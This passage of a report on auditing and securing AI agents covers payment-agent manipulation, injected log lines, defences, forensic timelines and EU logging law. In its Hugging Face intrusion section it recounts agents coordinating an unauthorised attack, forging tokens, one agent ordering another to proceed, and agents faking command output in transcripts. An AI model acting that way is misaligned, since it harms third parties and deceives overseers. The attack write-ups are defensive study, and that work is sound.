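The first two rates are near the top of what such an attacker could expect, because Louck and colleagues had improved the wording over three rounds. In the first round, the rates were 32% and 14%. The false statements are more worrying, since they worked on all 17 Google models tested, at rates from 23.3% to 73.3%. They worked on Claude Opus 5 in only 1.2% of cases, and it often resisted by treating the statement as something to check with the merchant. That is some evidence against Rahman and Kim's view, based on three models from 2024, that such deception gets more effective as models improve. Louck and colleagues found no consistent relation between capability and resistance, so a buyer would have to test the particular model.

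How the text arrives also matters. Google's consumer assistant rejected the strongest statement in all eight trials when the testers pasted it into the chat, but followed the same statement in all 12 trials when the assistant fetched it from a web page.

A user's own approval can also be too broad. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and demonstrated the eight most serious on their own test system, because no complete public deployment existed. In one demonstration, a user leaves an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant's terms state that the purchase may need an authorisation of up to $80. An agent meant to question such differences accepts the explanation, and the user approves an $80 limit that is described to them as headroom. The merchant then charges $80, which is within the limit the user signed, and every signature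 is valid.

Aviv and colleagues propose that ordinary code, not a model, should enforce the user's limit, and that merchant text should never justify raising it. The approval screen should show the exact maximum and warn if the user hasn't restricted the seller, and the signature should cover only what the screen displayed. These measures seem sound and would have stopped the $80 charge.

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP, with a different check for each attack. The agent no longer supplies a user's identity when it looks up payment details, so it cannot ask for another user's details. Code compares each line and price in the cart with a saved copy of the listing. These two checks stopped the first two attacks without blocking legitimate purchases. They rejected none of the 68 carts that resulted from a false statement, because each contained a displayed product at its displayed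 price.

To catch manipulated purchases, A-VIP asks the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest match. It flagged all 68, but it was bound to, because every promoted product cost more than the cheapest match. A merchant who promotes a product at the lowest price avoids this check. A-VIP also asked for confirmation in 16 of 24 legitimate requests for a more expensive product. The eight it let through were the only ones that stated a budget, so a generous budget seems to let a manipulated purchase through as well.

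Precise limits help prevent simpler fraud. When Louck and colleagues applied AP2's limits to recorded attacks, a list of permitted sellers stopped all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a price ceiling stopped all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling missed all 597 unwanted extras, which did not change the total. AP2's sample agent for purchases made with the user present leaves these limits empty.

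### Comparing a request with the server's own facts

The recovery agent's runtime could apply the same idea to restarts by asking for reasons in a form that code can check. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have the agent send a structured claim with each tool call. The claim states the purpose, the tool, the expected effect, the level of risk and any untrusted text the agent relied on. The server compares it with records that the model cannot change, such as the user's certified intent and the current policy. For a numerical limit, such as the number of records affected, the rule is

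actual call ≤ agent's claim ≤ user's intent

A contradiction blocks the call, an uncertain claim goes to a person, and the call may proceed if the claim matches. No claim can give the agent a permission it didn't already have.

The design produced the intended result in all 136 of Zhu and Wang's test scenarios, and let through none of the 96 with a serious contradiction. They wrote the scenarios themselves, so this mainly shows that the software follows its rules. In a check based on AgentDojo, an outside benchmark, existing controls had already kept all 12 attack proposals from going straight through. The new layer changed the outcome to an outright refusal for those with contradictions.

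Friday's restart contains no contradiction. The engineer wanted the site running, restarts are an approved way to do that, and the claim would truthfully name the orders database. An agent that failed to mention the untrusted log lines would have its call blocked, but one that mentioned them could have its call allowed if the policy rated restarts as low or medium risk. Measuring the database just before the restart would help. Zhu and Wang include such evidence in their model but do not test it in their prototype.

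### Following untrusted text through the system

Code can track where a text came from instead of judging its content. Chen and colleagues describe two such designs. CaMeL separates untrusted data from the trusted instructions that decide which steps to take, and FIDES attaches labels for confidentiality and integrity. A label based on origin is useful against false statements because it does not depend on detecting an instruction. Code has to maintain the label, since Hu's results show how easily a model drops it from a summary.

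The shop's rule might be that no request derived from untrusted text can restart a database. But the monitoring agent's job is to read logs, and outsiders can influence the log lines behind both its genuine request on Tuesday night and its manipulated request on Friday. Both requests therefore get the same label, and blocking both would make the agent useless for repairs.

The label is more useful as a trigger for another check. The recovery agent's runtime could require a fresh measurement for any restart based on untrusted text, and allow the restart immediately if the database doesn't respond. This rule would have delayed Friday's request, because the database was responding. An attacker would then also have to make the database look faulty, which is usually harder than getting a line into a log.

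### What a person can confirm

Human confirmation is the usual last resort, and both payment studies show how it can fail. The user in the camera example saw the $80 limit and approved it because the screen showed the merchant's explanation and no warning. Louck and colleagues acknowledge that their rule depends on users reading the question instead of approving automatically.

The engineer at the shop would do little better with a message that said only "Monitoring agent requests restart of orders-db. Approve?" A better message would explain that the database just answered a test query, that the request is based on a line from the public search box, and that a restart would lose unsaved orders. Code should supply these facts, because a manipulated model might describe the situation however the planted line suggests.

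The engineer's signature should cover the exact text on the screen, and the log should keep that text. An investigator can then judge what the engineer could have known. Otherwise, the signature may just shift blame to an engineer who had no real chance to notice the problem.

Circumstances can also change while the request waits. Zhu and Wang require the server to reload the current facts and repeat its checks before it acts on an approval, although they tested only the stage before approval. For the restart, this means measuring the database again after the engineer approves. It also seems wise to ask for approval only when an action is hard to undo, since people who get dozens of harmless questions a day soon stop reading them.

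### Influence outside the recorded messages

All of these controls depend on the system detecting the exchange. Two agents can influence each other without sending a request, for instance by reading and writing a shared incident file. A complete log of their requests would then omit the text that influenced them.

Aviv and colleagues show how this could happen in payments when several companies' agents use the same tool service. In their demonstration, a competing merchant learns details of a live transaction through a tool with a misleadingly similar name, then uses them to get the payment provider to act on its behalf. The audit trail identifies only the shared platform. Aviv and colleagues propose tying each tool name to one server and requiring a signature on every tool call that covers the caller, its role and the transaction. More signing does help in this case, because it would record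 who made the call.

Collusion among the people who run the controls is harder to deal with. Zhu and Wang's guarantee does not cover colluding administrators or a fully compromised enforcement process. Only evidence from outside the group can expose such collusion, as with the collusion that Du and colleagues tested.

| Gap | Why the record looks sound | Further control | What can still go wrong |
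|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated sender | The agent sends a genuine request that its permissions allow. | A fresh measurement before the action, and narrow limits on what the agent may order | The harmful action fits the limits and the measurement. |
| Compromised runtime | The intruder can get genuine signatures and write false entries. | A separate signing service with its own rules and log, attestation, and receipts signed by the tools | The intruder stays within the signing rules, or takes over the tools as well. |
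| False content | The signature covers the statement, whether or not it is true. | A signed receipt or a direct measurement from the system that the statement describes | That system is faulty, or the receipt is out of date. |
| Unrecorded channel | The log contains every request, but not the shared file or tool result that influenced an agent. | A gateway for all tool calls, a record of what each agent reads, and no other network access | The agents find a route that nobody thought to close. |
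| Colluding parties | All the logs agree, because their keepers agreed on what to leave out. | Records from a party with no stake in the outcome, such as a bank, a hosting company or the affected customer | That party joins in, or never observed the event. |

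## Investigating an incident and meeting record-keeping rules

The shop lost orders at noon on Friday, and an investigator has to explain why. The investigator should establish what happened before looking for a cause, because an early theory tends to determine which records people look for and which they let expire.

### From the saved log to a timeline

To preserve the evidence, the investigator first copies the logs, the store of full messages, the key registry and the revocation history, then hashes the copies and gives the hashes to someone outside the company. The operator suspends routine deletion. The investigator should get the witness's saved lengths and hashes directly from the witness, not from the operator's record of them. The monitoring agent's model version, prompt and runtime should also be saved, since an automatic update could replace all three overnight.

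Next, the investigator recomputes the hash chain, compares it with every witness value, and checks each signature against the key that was valid on Friday. Because a failed forgery is also evidence, the investigator keeps any record that fails these checks in the file and notes the failure.

The investigator can then rebuild the tree of requests. They follow the parent hashes back from the restart to the engineer's instruction, then search forwards from there to find branches that the backward search missed, such as one where a second agent read the same log line but has not yet acted on it.

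Both operators' copies then go side by side. The investigator should match them by hash, because clocks disagree. A request and its acknowledgement are enough to estimate by how much:

offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

The monitoring agent's runtime sends the request at T1 and gets the acknowledgement at T4, by its own clock. The recovery agent's runtime receives the request at T2 and replies at T3, by its clock. If T1 is 12:00:00.0, T2 is 12:00:03.1, T3 is 12:00:03.2 and T4 is 12:00:00.3, the recovery agent's clock is about 3 seconds fast. The two messages spent 0.2 seconds travelling in total, so this estimate is off by at most 0.1 seconds.

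With the times corrected, Friday's main records look like this:

| Time | Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00:00 | The engineer's signed instruction and policy | The holder of the engineer's key approved restarts within stated limits | Whether the engineer would have approved this one |
| 11:52:10 | A line in the server log | The web server recorded this search text | Who typed it |
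| 11:59:48 | The monitoring agent's saved context | The runtime reported giving the model that line | Whether the line changed the model's decision |
| 12:00:00 | The signed restart request | The monitoring agent's key signed these words | Why the model wrote them |
| 12:00:00 | The recovery agent's signed acknowledgement | The request arrived | Whether anyone tested the database |
| 12:00:05 | The database's own log | The database reported answering queries until it restarted, then losing unsaved orders | Who ordered the restart |
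| 12:10:00 | The witness's saved hash | Nobody has changed the earlier log entries since 12:10 | Whether the operator left something out before then |

Investigators should record each gap in the timeline as a separate entry, with its start, end and possible explanations. Friday's timeline has a gap after the acknowledgement, where there should be a record of a health check. The recovery agent's runtime may have skipped the check or failed to log it, and reading the runtime's code should show which happened.

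### The sender and the cause

The signed request identifies the monitoring agent as the sender, but the loss had several causes. The orders would have been preserved if the attacker had not planted the line, if the agent had diagnosed the fault correctly, if somebody had tested the database, or if the policy had banned restarts during trading hours. Fixing the recovery agent would probably help most, although it did exactly what it was asked to do.

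To test one of these explanations, the investigator can run the monitoring agent's model 20 times on the saved context and 20 times on a copy without the planted line, using tools that record the model's tool calls without executing them. If the model outputs a restart request in 17 of the runs with the line and in none without it, the line almost certainly affected the output. A single rerun would show little, because the model's output varies from run to run.

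Asking a model to read the log and identify the agent at fault is quicker, but early results were poor. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. Their best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing, and even OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, leading reasoning models of the time, were too inaccurate for practical use.

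Models have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to what is possible now. A harder problem is that the test involves identifying one responsible agent and one decisive step, while Friday's failure had at least four contributing causes, including a policy that a person wrote. A model's answer is a useful lead if somebody checks it against the records.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

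In July 2026 investigators had to reconstruct a much larger incident, mostly without signed records. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software, and meant each agent to work in isolation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents turned a shared server for software packages into an unauthorised message board and used it to coordinate an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

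Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports an analysis of the attacker's full action log of more than 17,000 events and lists the model behind them as still unknown. The company later released a longer timeline, which Willison (2026) calls extremely detailed. The timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), gives a total of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but describes them as the actions Hugging Face was able to recover rather than as a full log.

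Hugging Face took the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents used as a base, and compared them with logs from its own servers. The agents had full control of the outside machine and could have edited the logs on it. The comparison is therefore an important check, but it can confirm only the actions that touched Hugging Face's systems.

The two companies made the connection by comparing their findings. On 20 July, OpenAI recovered Hugging Face credentials from an outside account where its agents had stored files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face also reported finding the same outside account, and the network name of OpenAI's package server, in its own investigation. The match was convincing because each company had collected its evidence separately.

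A signature added at the edge of OpenAI's network would probably not have identified OpenAI much sooner. The agents directed much of the attack from the outside machine, so Hugging Face would have received new requests from there without OpenAI's signature.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, and could remove non-public information from their report. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, whereas Hugging Face's summary refers throughout to "the agent".

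### What signed records would have added

Agents on the message board were hard to follow because they chose their own names. Wijk and colleagues first thought PHASEONE was a stage of a project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted.

Some agents responded by signing their messages. By the end of that day they had used 19 keys to sign 429 messages, less than 1% of those on the board. The first key appeared less than seven hours before the last action that Hugging Face recovered. No independent party had confirmed which agent held which key, so a valid signature showed only that a message came from the same key holder as earlier messages signed with that key. At least one agent acted on a signed order without checking the signature.

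For everything else, Wijk and colleagues had to search for the author. They drew 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts, which record the reasoning and actions of individual agents, for the action that produced each message. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Two of those six dated from periods missing from a transcript because the agent's container (its isolated workspace) had reset.

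The same method had earlier exposed a serious gap in the set of about 285 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues first worked with. OpenAI took around 300 messages about the attack, looked for their authors in that set, and found only a quarter of them. Any investigator can test whether records are complete by sampling one party's records and looking for the same events in another's. If 93 out of 100 sampled events match, the true share is probably between 86% and 97%.

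With separate keys, investigators could have looked up much of what they had to search for. OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the package server. If each run had used its own key, held outside the agent's container, the server could have recorded which run wrote each message.

Signed timestamps would have helped as well. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues estimated them from clues such as commands that printed the date. In their tests the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours out, and the tests over-represented periods with plenty of clues.

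OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out. If a witness had held hourly hashes of the board somewhere the agents could not reach, investigators could have checked whether the older messages were intact.

### What signatures would have missed

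OpenAI reports that agents built the first message board, in May, with the credentials they had been given and without exploiting any flaw, so they didn't need to forge anything. Signatures would have provided evidence of who wrote each post, but wouldn't have stopped the server from accepting it.

Later, agents stole the package server's signing key and used it to make administrator tokens, which the server accepted. A signature check cannot detect these forged tokens, but an investigator can find them by comparing them with a list of the tokens the server issued, provided the list is stored where the agents cannot access it.

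When one agent gives another an order, investigators need to establish whether it had the authority to do so. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. A signature on that message would have identified the sender, but not shown whether it had the authority to approve the action. It had none, and a lineage record would have shown that no human instruction allowed the attack.

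False results are harder to handle. Some agents learned to run a hidden command instead of the one shown in their transcript and to substitute its output. Wijk and colleagues found successful examples in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all apparently small tests. OpenAI states that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless those logs are separate from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received. If software inside the agents' containers had signed each result, it would have signed the false ones too. Signing and logging therefore need to happen outside any machine an agent might take over.

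The investigators also disagreed about motive. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, partly because many already believed their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's summary describes the search for solutions as a primary driver. Signatures on the actions would not resolve this disagreement. Wijk and colleagues also could not rerun the main model to test their explanation, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

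Both investigations needed AI to read the logs. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack commands it needed to analyse. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. A company should have a model like this ready before an incident.

Wijk and colleagues mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Its agents once overlooked a large amount of data and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An AI-written timeline is easier to check if every statement includes the hash of its source record, so a person can open the original.

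An audit trail helps only if people act on what it shows. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package server as a message board. But on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The law requires much less than these investigations needed. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records should help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies what the records must contain only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Their records must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people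 who verified the result.

Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control. Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is short for a dispute, because a customer might bring a claim later than that. For a log entry dated 13 November 2026, the minimum period ends in mid-May 2027.

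Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs. It mentions no hashes, signatures or witnesses, so an ordinary file that the operator can edit could satisfy it. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, which a regulator might interpret to include some protection for logs. But a vendor who says the Act requires hash chains is overstating it.

The logging duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, both give the new date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into products, the industry federation Leaseurope gives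 2 August 2028.

These rules probably do not cover the shop's agents, since Annex III does not list repairing a retailer's database. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered. The builder of such an agent should design its logs now, because adding request hashes and separate keys to a finished system is much harder.

### Standards and drafts

Several documents go into more detail about logging, but they differ greatly in standing.

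| Document | Standing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft European standard, meant to support the AI Act | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | International standards project, at the draft stage in 2025 | Logging for AI systems in general |
| AIUC-1 | Private certification scheme for AI agents | Logging of agent activity, among many other controls |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft submitted to the IETF | A common format for agents' log records |
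| Signed action receipts | Individual drafts submitted to the IETF | A signed record of each action or decision |
| AIVS | Individual draft submitted to the IETF | A package of session records that an outsider can check |

The European standard matters most for legal compliance. Once the EU cites a finished standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A draft gives no such protection, and neither does an international standard unless the EU adopts and cites it. Builders should check what stage both standards have reached before designing a system to follow either.

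AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also sells insurance for AI agents. An AIUC-1 certificate does not show that the holder complies with the AI Act, though it may reassure a customer or an insurer.

The IETF drafts have the least standing. Anyone may submit an individual draft, and it expires after six months unless the author renews it. TRACE, the attestation format that the Linux Foundation governs, has more institutional support but no legal force either.

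These drafts, such as the compliance profile for signed receipts, can still be useful as designs. The profile's author, Gomes Marques, also maintains Asqav, which produces such receipts, so he has a stake in how companies interpret the rules. A builder can use the technical advice but should check any claim about legal duties against the Act itself.
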